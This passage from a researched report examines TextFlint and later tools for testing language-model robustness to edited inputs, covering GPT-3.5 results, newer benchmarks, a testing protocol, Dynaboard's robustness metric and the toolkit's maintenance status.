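| text-davinci-003, no examples | 66.84 | 55.59 | 11.25 |
| text-davinci-003, one example | 88.20 | 70.75 | 17.45 |
| text-davinci-003, three examples | 89.64 | 68.04 | 21.60 |
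| BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD | 87.09 | 32.47 | 54.62 |

When prompted with three examples, text-davinci-003 starts from about the same score as BERT and loses less than half as much. A plausible reason is that BERT learned from SQuAD's training questions that matching words between the question and the passage usually works, while text-davinci-003 had only three examples to learn from. This explanation is uncertain because OpenAI didn't disclose which tasks it used to train the GPT models, and SQuAD may have been one of them.

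The smallest drop in the table occurred when text-davinci-003 was given no examples, which was also the setting where it performed worst. It matched the answer key exactly on only 42.76% of the original questions, far below its F1 of 66.84%. It probably found many of the answers but added extra words, and F1 gives partial credit for such answers while exact match gives none. Examples in the prompt show the model how short an answer should be.

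The advantage of text-davinci-003 over BERT also depends on what the transformation changes. When a masked language model rewrote the question instead of the passage, text-davinci-003, given three examples, lost 9.63 points and BERT lost 7.70. Some of the rewritten questions may differ in meaning from the originals, which would lower both models' scores.

### The headline drops

According to the abstract, average performance fell by up to 35.74% in natural language inference and 43.59% in sentiment analysis. These figures are percentage points, and each average seems to be taken over three prompts for a single test. The first figure matches the drop for AddSent on MultiNLI with three examples, where accuracy fell from 73.66% to 37.92%. The inference tables include a larger drop, from 94.65% to 45.41%, for SwapAnt on SNLI, another inference dataset.

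The sentiment figure is close to the result for RevNon, which reverses the opinions about everything except the target. On restaurant reviews, with no examples in the prompt, RevNon lowered the score from 91.58% to 47.93%, a drop of 43.65 points. With three examples, the drop was 22 points, and the AddDiff drop shrank from 34 points to three. The examples may have made it clear that the question was about one aspect and not the whole review. If so, an ambiguous instruction caused much of the headline drop.

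Chen and colleagues also conclude that GPT-3.5 is more sensitive to numbers than fine-tuned models. Their NumWord results mostly point the other way. (MRPC and QQP are sets of sentence pairs that may or may not mean the same thing.)

| Dataset | text-davinci-003, three examples (%) | BERT, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, genres in its training data | 71.59 → 46.49 | 83.09 → 49.40 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 74.99 → 41.59 | 82.97 → 46.06 |
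| SNLI | 75.00 → 67.29 | 91.67 → 58.33 |
| MRPC | 67.99 → 97.51 | 91.14 → 0.00 |
| QQP | 83.35 → 71.06 | 89.92 → 48.58 |

BERT lost more in every row. But the MRPC row is a reason to be wary of all five rows, since changing a number is unlikely to have made one model nearly perfect at the task and the other unable to do it. As in the 2021 inference test, every transformed pair has the same intended label, here "different", so the scores may largely reflect each model's bias toward one label. The much weaker text-davinci-001 rose from 56.05% to 98.42% on the same test.

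A prompt can make a model lean toward one label. The published one-example prompts for MultiNLI always use an entailment as the example. With those prompts, text-davinci-001 scored 98.16% on the original SwapAnt items and 4.36% after the swap. A model that copied "entailment" from the example would produce such scores if nearly all the original items were entailments. The prompt should include either an example of every label or no examples.

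### Replies outside the label set

IMDB is a collection of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". The prompt listed those two options, but text-davinci-003 often replied "neutral", and more often as the number of examples grew. Its accuracy with the best prompt was 92.50% without examples, 88.69% with three and, on a sample of 1,000 reviews, 84.50% with nine. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on a sentiment task with three classes. They also found that shorter examples worked better.

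These replies lowered accuracy more than the transformations did. Going from no examples to three lowered average accuracy on the original reviews by about six points, while none of the five transformations lowered it by more than 3.4 points. If only the transformed scores had been reported, errors that the model was already making would have been attributed to the transformations.

On tasks that require a label for each word, unreadable replies can leave a model without a result. The tables show a dash wherever too many replies broke the required format, as happened with text-davinci-001 on part-of-speech tagging.

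### The Chinese datasets

Four of the 21 datasets are Chinese. Three are for named entity recognition, including one about scheduling that the team built, and one is for part-of-speech tagging. With three examples, text-davinci-003 reached an F1 of 51% to 57% on the entity recognition datasets and 77% on the tagging dataset. On the news dataset MSRANER, three examples raised F1 from 23.02% to 57.14%, which again suggests that the model needed to see the expected format.

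These scores are all for unaltered text. The study includes no results on transformed Chinese text, and Chinese word segmentation isn't among its nine tasks, so it offers no evidence about robustness in Chinese.

### Were the more capable models more robust?

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), an overlapping team, compared six GPT models on the same 21 datasets in a follow-up, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. They conclude that more capable models were not generally more robust. The models' robustness was fairly similar except on aspect-based sentiment analysis, where it differed most. The table shows results for RevTgt, a transformation for that task, on laptop reviews with three examples in the prompt.

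| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Transformed accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 83.44 | 50.26 | 33.18 |
| code-davinci-002 | 97.00 | 64.33 | 32.67 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.48 | 56.65 | 28.83 |
| text-davinci-003 | 85.98 | 59.14 | 26.84 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 90.45 | 53.62 | 36.83 |

The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo scores higher than text-davinci-003 on the original reviews but lower on the reversed ones. The code-davinci-002 row is less reliable because Ye and colleagues tested that model and davinci, the sixth model, on only 100 items per dataset. With 100 items and an accuracy near 64%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

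The general conclusion is plausible, but one argument for it fails. Chen and colleagues tested models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a model chooses which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. They report that after genders were swapped, accuracy was about 37% for text-davinci-003 and about 50% for text-davinci-001, and suggest that greater capability reduced robustness. But text-davinci-001 scored only 51% on the original items, which is about what random guessing would achieve, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

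When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of the davinci model's prompts, the share of usable replies fell sharply on most of the datasets they tried.

### Newer models, tested with other tools

All six models have been superseded, and no TextFlint results appear to have been published for models from 2025 or 2026. The evidence about recent models comes from other tools that edit test items. Scores from these tools aren't directly comparable with TextFlint's or with each other. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025), a survey, lists the lack of unified metrics and benchmarks as one of the field's main problems.

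*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It edits questions from eight public benchmarks in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. Some edits damage words, for example with typing errors or extra spaces. Others pad the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, add context such as a persona, or paraphrase the question. The table covers six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the drop under the most harmful edit of its kind, averaged over those six benchmarks.

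| Model | Word damage | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The drop of about 21% that the paper highlights is presumably the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B, the least robust model on average. The two commercial models lost much less to padding, but damaged words lowered their scores about as much as those of the other models. Using the most harmful of several edits overstates the typical loss, because the lowest of several noisy scores is partly due to chance.

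A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption because it counts even a swap between two nearly tied models. Rank correlations are more informative because they measure how much the order changed. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94. Without examples in the prompt, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91, so the order barely changed. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67, so the order changed considerably.

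Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits. They record whether each answer is right (1) or wrong (0) and split the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item across its edited versions

The brittleness score is the within-item part of the variance divided by the total. It was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. A model can have a high score even if few of its answers change. Suppose a model always gets 95 of 100 questions right and gets the other five right on half of their versions. Its accuracy is 97.5%, the total variance is 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.0244, and the within-item part is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so its brittleness is 51%. The team ran each test only once, so the within-item part includes any randomness in the model's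 replies.

The labels in *Brittlebench* look sound. A language model judged 100 items for each combination of benchmark and edit, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. Three expert annotators also checked samples of the riskiest edits. But none of the edits is supposed to change the answer, so *Brittlebench* has no counterpart to RevTgt and can't test whether a model changes its answer when it should.

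*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) does include such changes. It used GPT-4o to edit about 100 items for each test and task, with edits ranging from spelling to negation and dialect, and tested models from BERT to GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The large language models were more robust than BERT and its contemporaries but still failed on many edits, and the two reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning ones on some tasks. Fluent edits, especially negation, generally hurt performance more than misspellings. This is a reason to favour TextFlint's task-specific transformations over Typos and Ocr.

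Reasoning before answering may help with typing errors. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, ran Qwen3-8B on 164 arithmetic problems with its reasoning switched on and off. Typos from hitting neighbouring keys lowered its score by 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 points with it. In *Brittlebench*, however, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The two studies used different models, tasks and edits, so whether reasoning helps is still an open question.

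### If the model has already seen the test

Most of the datasets TextFlint supports have been public for years, and a language model may have been trained on them. This could make the drop in score on transformed text look too large or too small. It looks too large if the model has memorised answers but reproduces them only when the wording is exact, because this inflates the original score. It looks too small if the model also reproduces them for edited items.

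Hu and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems by rewriting the questions as transcribed speech. The average score of five open models fell by 8.99 points on GSM8K, an old public set, and by 7.09 points on GSM1k, a set of new questions that other researchers had written in the same style. Memorisation therefore can't account for most of the loss.

For inference, clues in the benchmark seem to be the bigger problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from the sentence pairs, which should make many of them unanswerable. They measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy survived:

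share kept = (accuracy after the edit − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so a model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps 47% of its accuracy above chance. The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset written to fool strong models. Having an item's source text in a model's public training data made no consistent difference. The team then wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the items in MultiNLI's style than on those without its known clues, such as negation words in contradictions.

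A small drop on MultiNLI may therefore mean only that the edit left the clues intact. A team can avoid this problem by transforming a few hundred items of its own.

In the same study, removing nouns led DeepSeek-V4-Pro to give a single label to 87% of the MultiNLI items, up from 52%. By raw accuracy, it kept 22% of its above-chance performance. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the label preference by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest, the share rose to 49%.

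### Running a valid test today

A team can generate TextFlint's files once and send the items to the language model through its own script, as follows:

1. Write at least three prompts before looking at any results, and use the same ones for the original and transformed items. Transform only the item, leaving the instruction, the solved examples and the answer options alone. Record the model version, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the reasoning setting.
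2. Ask for a fixed form of answer. Count unreadable or out-of-range replies as wrong, but report their share separately for the original and transformed items.
3. Run the original items twice with identical settings, to see how many answers change when nothing else does.
4. Run the transformed items and match each one to its original by ID number. Count the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right, separately for each prompt.
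5. Count how often the model gives each label. If one label takes over after the transformation, the accuracy says little about understanding.
6. Do a blind audit of the labels before interpreting the drop.

The third step is easy to skip, particularly at temperature zero. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) notes that any temperature above zero can give different answers to identical inputs. But Hu and colleagues used settings that should always pick the most likely next word, and 7.5% of answers still flipped between right and wrong when they reran the same clean items. They attribute this to small differences in how the hardware groups and adds up its calculations. Hosted models may vary more or less, so each team has to measure the variation in its own model.

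The fourth step matters because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones in the overall accuracy. Tran describes an edit that swaps easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". Its net effect on accuracy was close to zero for every model, yet around 50 of each model's answers changed. *FLUKE* counts changes in both directions as a lack of robustness, which is fair as long as the tester also knows how many answers would have changed without the edit.

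Suppose a team tests 1,000 items. Between the two runs on the original text, 38 answers go from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right. After the transformation, 80 go from right to wrong and 50 the other way. Accuracy has fallen by three points, and 13% of the answers have changed, against 7.5% with no edit at all. The approximate margin of error for the fall is:

1.96 × √(80 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 2.2 points

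The drop is probably real, but it could be as small as one point. If the three prompts give drops of 1, 3 and 9 points, the team should report all three, because the average of about four would hide how much they differ.

*FLUKE* offers a good model for the audit. Its annotators labelled each modified classification item without seeing the original label. They could choose "not sure" or an equivalent, and the team discarded items that drew that answer. Without such a check, items whose meaning has changed can make the loss of accuracy look larger. Hu and colleagues found that compressing a spoken question into concise text lowered accuracy by 24.1% in relative terms, but by only 14.9% on the items where a language model judged that the question had stayed the same.

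Testing a short list of transformations takes a modest number of replies. With 1,000 items, three prompts, two runs on the originals and five transformations that apply to every item, a team needs 1,000 × 3 × (2 + 5) = 21,000 replies per model. If that is too many, dropping a transformation is better than dropping the second run on the original text.

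## Who used TextFlint and whether it is still maintained

The published evidence that people have used TextFlint comes mostly from Fudan University, whose researchers wrote it, and from one outside project, Facebook's evaluation service Dynaboard. Use here includes running the software, reusing its datasets or building it into another service. A citation alone doesn't mean that anyone tested a model with it.

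### Use at Fudan

The two 2023 studies of OpenAI's GPT models are the most extensive use of TextFlint since its release. Ye and colleagues write that 16 of their 21 datasets came from TextFlint. The earlier GPT-3.5 study used the same 21 datasets but has results on transformed versions of only 16, so these are probably the 16 they mean. It isn't clear whether the team generated new items or reused files from 2021.

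Fudan's researchers already knew the toolkit's quirks, so neither study shows that an outsider could use it as easily.

### Dynaboard

The best-documented outside use of TextFlint dates from June 2021, three months after its release. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) described an evaluation service for Dynabench, a platform where people write examples meant to be hard for current models. Most of the team worked at Facebook and the rest at Stanford. Researchers uploaded their models instead of reporting their own scores, and the service ran every model on the same data and virtual hardware. It could also rescore old models whenever the team added a new test.

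Dynaboard had leaderboards for natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. It gave each model separate scores for performance (measured by F1), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness.

Ma and colleagues used seven universal transformations from TextFlint to make the edits for the robustness score: Typos, Keyboard, Ocr, SpellingError, Contraction, Punctuation (which adds punctuation at the end of a sentence) and WordCase (which changes capital letters). They wanted to start with typing errors and expected the score to evolve. They thank the TextFlint team for its help with the toolkit.

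Ma and colleagues used only seven of TextFlint's 80 transformations. They used none of the 60 task-specific ones, although TextFlint had some for three of the four tasks. Those were the most distinctive part of TextFlint, whereas libraries such as NLPAug could already add typing errors.

For the fairness score, the team wrote its own program instead of using TextFlint's Prejudice transformation. The program swaps gendered words and replaces first names with names more common in another ethnic group. It skips examples that contain a familiar named entity, so that the restaurant "Red Robin" doesn't become "Red Kayla". The team spot-checked these fairness edits by hand but reports no similar check of TextFlint's edits. This gap is minor because changes to spelling and capitalization rarely affect the right answer in these four tasks.

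Whether Dynabench still calculates the robustness score, and whether the team ever went beyond the original seven transformations, is unclear.

### Rewarding answers that stay the same

Dynaboard's robustness score is the percentage of predictions that stay the same after the edits. Wang and colleagues instead compared accuracy or F1 before and after. The two measures can disagree, because they count changed answers differently:

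drop in accuracy = a − b

robustness score = 100 − a − b − c

Here a is the percentage of items that go from right to wrong, b is the percentage that go from wrong to right, and c is the percentage that go from one wrong answer to another. Gains cancel losses only in the first formula, so the Dynaboard score reflects instability that a change in accuracy may not show.

The score also needs no labels, so a company could calculate it on its customers' messages without paying anyone to annotate them. It also shows the largest possible drop in accuracy. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, kept 79.21% of its sentiment predictions, so its accuracy on those items can't have fallen by more than 20.79 points.

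A model can get a high score by being consistently wrong. The sentiment leaderboard included a program that always gives the most common answer in the training data.

| Model | F1 (%) | Robustness score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 72.75 | 66.81 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 65.82 | 57.39 |
| Always the most common answer | 35.93 | 100.00 | 57.94 |

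A weak trained model can also score higher for robustness than a stronger one. In natural language inference, FastText, a much simpler classifier than BERT, scored 69.14 for robustness to BERT's 66.38. Its F1 was only 31.29%, less than half of BERT's and slightly worse than always giving the same answer. In question answering, a program that returned the whole passage as its answer had an F1 of 5.99% but scored 91.61 for robustness, higher than every real model except ELECTRA-large.

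Ma and colleagues knew about this problem. They call such baselines "obviously efficient and robust" and give F1 half the weight in the overall score so that useless models don't win:

overall score = 0.5 × F1 + 0.125 × (sum of the other four scores, each divided by its exchange rate)

The exchange rate converts each score into points of F1. To calculate it, Ma and colleagues rank the models by F1. For each pair of neighbours, they divide the difference in the other score by the difference in F1, then average the results, ignoring minus signs. For robustness on the sentiment task, the printed scores give a rate of about 1.09, so about 1.09 points of robustness count as much as one point of F1.

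Even with half the weight on F1, the program that always gives the same answer scores about half a point higher overall than FastText. FastText's F1 is 17.39 points higher, which adds 8.7 points to its lead in the overall score. The constant program gains 3.9 points on robustness, where it gets about 11.5 to FastText's 7.6, and 5.0 on fairness, a score that is also higher when predictions don't change. It also has small advantages in speed and memory.

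Counting only the items that a model originally got right wouldn't solve this, because a constant answer stays right wherever it was right before. It would be better to report F1 on the edited text next to the robustness score. The constant program's F1 would still be about 36%, which would show that it is a poor model.

Dynaboard's measure also works only for edits that should not change the correct answer. If applied to RevTgt's edits, it would penalise a model for correctly changing its prediction.

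### Papers that cite TextFlint

Awesome LLM Papers, an online reading list, showed 79 citations for the conference paper in December 2025. The figure is only a rough guide, since the list isn't a scholarly index and the count is undated.

The count may also be too low, because it covers only TextFlint's conference paper and not its preprint. The package page for TextFlint 0.0.4 lists the preprint as the paper to cite, while the page for version 0.0.5 lists the conference paper. Ma and colleagues, the most prominent outside users, cite the preprint, so the count leaves them out.

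Four later papers show how little a citation can mean:

- Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, in *NL-Augmenter*, compare TextFlint with their own library.
- Chen and colleagues criticise its filtering of texts and present RobTest as an alternative.
- *Tau-Eval* (2025), about tools that remove identifying details from text, includes TextFlint among related work. It describes TextFlint as a source of varied text noise that is more suited to testing models than to studying the noise itself.
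- Liu and colleagues, who retrained code-writing models on altered instructions, cite it along with CheckList and TextAttack.

None of the four papers seems to have run TextFlint. Liu and colleagues cite it especially loosely, to support a statement that code-writing models become less reliable when their prompts change, though none of the three papers cited for this tested such models. The nine edits that Liu and colleagues used have names such as ButterFingers and SwapCharacters, which aren't TextFlint's.

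Four papers are too few to estimate what share of the 79 actually used TextFlint. Apart from Dynaboard, though, published studies that clearly ran it are hard to find, whether on named entities, document retrieval or code.

### The state of the software

As of March 2025, nobody had uploaded a change to TextFlint's repository since 27 September 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The owners had not archived the repository, which would have marked it as closed.

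| | TextFlint | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Repository created | March 2021 | October 2019 |
| Last push | September 2022 | July 2024 |
| Stars | 643 | 3,113 |
| Forks | 95 | 414 |
| Open issues | 6 | 72 |
| Tagged versions | 5 | 19 |
| Licence | GPL-3.0 | MIT |

Stars and forks don't directly measure use, since a star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy. TextAttack had nearly five times as many stars as TextFlint, partly because it had a head start. It also gained them faster, averaging about 47 a month over the life of its repository, compared with about 13 for TextFlint. TextFlint had few open issues, but that could be because it had few users to report bugs.

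TextFlint was under active development for about 18 months, and it's hard to tell which release came last. Version 0.0.5 supports 13 tasks, according to its package page. Undated release notes from Safety CLI list six new Chinese tasks and three new English ones, and the English tasks alone would bring the original 12 to 15. The notes may describe a later version, or the developers may not have updated the task count. TextFlint's repository page still gave the count as 13 in March 2025, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

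TextFlint's documentation and a copy of the project on GitLink, a Chinese code-hosting site, were still online in June 2026. The documentation has a 2021 copyright notice and lists no module for translation, though translation is one of the tasks in the release notes.

A bigger concern is that the data downloads may no longer work. Wang and colleagues promised that users could download all 6,903 transformed datasets, and the repository page links to a separate project website for the data, the published results and an online demo. If the downloads don't work, users can generate new test sets from the same source data, but they may not get the same items, which would make it hard to compare a new model with the 2021 scores.

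The package requires Python 3.7 or later but may not work with current versions. The developers used Python 3.9 to upload versions 0.0.4 and 0.0.5, so a separate Python 3.9 environment is a sensible place to start. It's best to try each transformation on about ten items before planning a study around it. Some transformations, such as OOV, download word lists, so they could fail even if the package installs correctly. The attack module may be the most fragile part, because it depends on TextAttack, which kept changing for almost two years after TextFlint's last push.

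The GPL-3.0 licence is unlikely to be a problem for someone who only wants to generate test files. It allows anyone to use and modify the code, but a company that distributes a program containing TextFlint's code generally has to release that program's source under the same terms. TextAttack's MIT licence has no such condition.

### Why outside use seems so limited

Companies that test their models privately leave no public record of it, so TextFlint may have had more users than published sources suggest. There are several plausible explanations for why so little public evidence of its use exists, but some are better supported than others.

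Competition from other libraries is the best-supported explanation. TextAttack was already established when TextFlint appeared, and NL-Augmenter later offered 117 transformations to TextFlint's 80 and supported many more languages. Dhole and colleagues also recruited contributors to NL-Augmenter through a workshop, and its paper has well over 100 authors, many of whom presumably had a reason to use or recommend the library. Most of TextFlint's authors, by contrast, came from a single university.

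Dhole and colleagues' comparison table also understates the resources TextFlint uses. It lists only language models as a resource for TextFlint's transformations, although the package page mentions WordNet, word embeddings, a dictionary of spelling mistakes and summaries from Wikipedia. Still, none of this directly shows that anyone considered TextFlint and chose a rival.

The last push to TextFlint's repository came two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rush that followed, from models trained for one task to models that follow a prompt, therefore can't explain why work on TextFlint stopped, though it may explain why work didn't resume. Newer tools are built with prompted models in mind. The catalogue for Tran's perturber, for instance, explains why each edit might affect a large language model.

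The GPT studies suggest that TextFlint's design is not a technical obstacle to its use, even though its tasks and reports assume a model trained to produce fixed labels. The design may still put off people with little interest in tasks such as part-of-speech tagging.

There is no direct evidence, such as a record of failed installations, that outdated dependencies kept people from using TextFlint. They are a plausible cause because the package has gone years without an update, but they probably don't explain the low uptake in 2021 and early 2022, when the developers were still updating the code.

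Another possibility is that the most distinctive transformations are the hardest to reuse. RevTgt needs reviews in which someone has marked the opinion words for each aspect, and the name transformations need labelled names, while Typos needs only text. This fits Dynaboard, where Ma and colleagues needed edits that would work across four tasks and many datasets, and chose seven simple ones. But this is only one case, and they describe their choice as a focus on typing errors, not as a way to avoid annotation.
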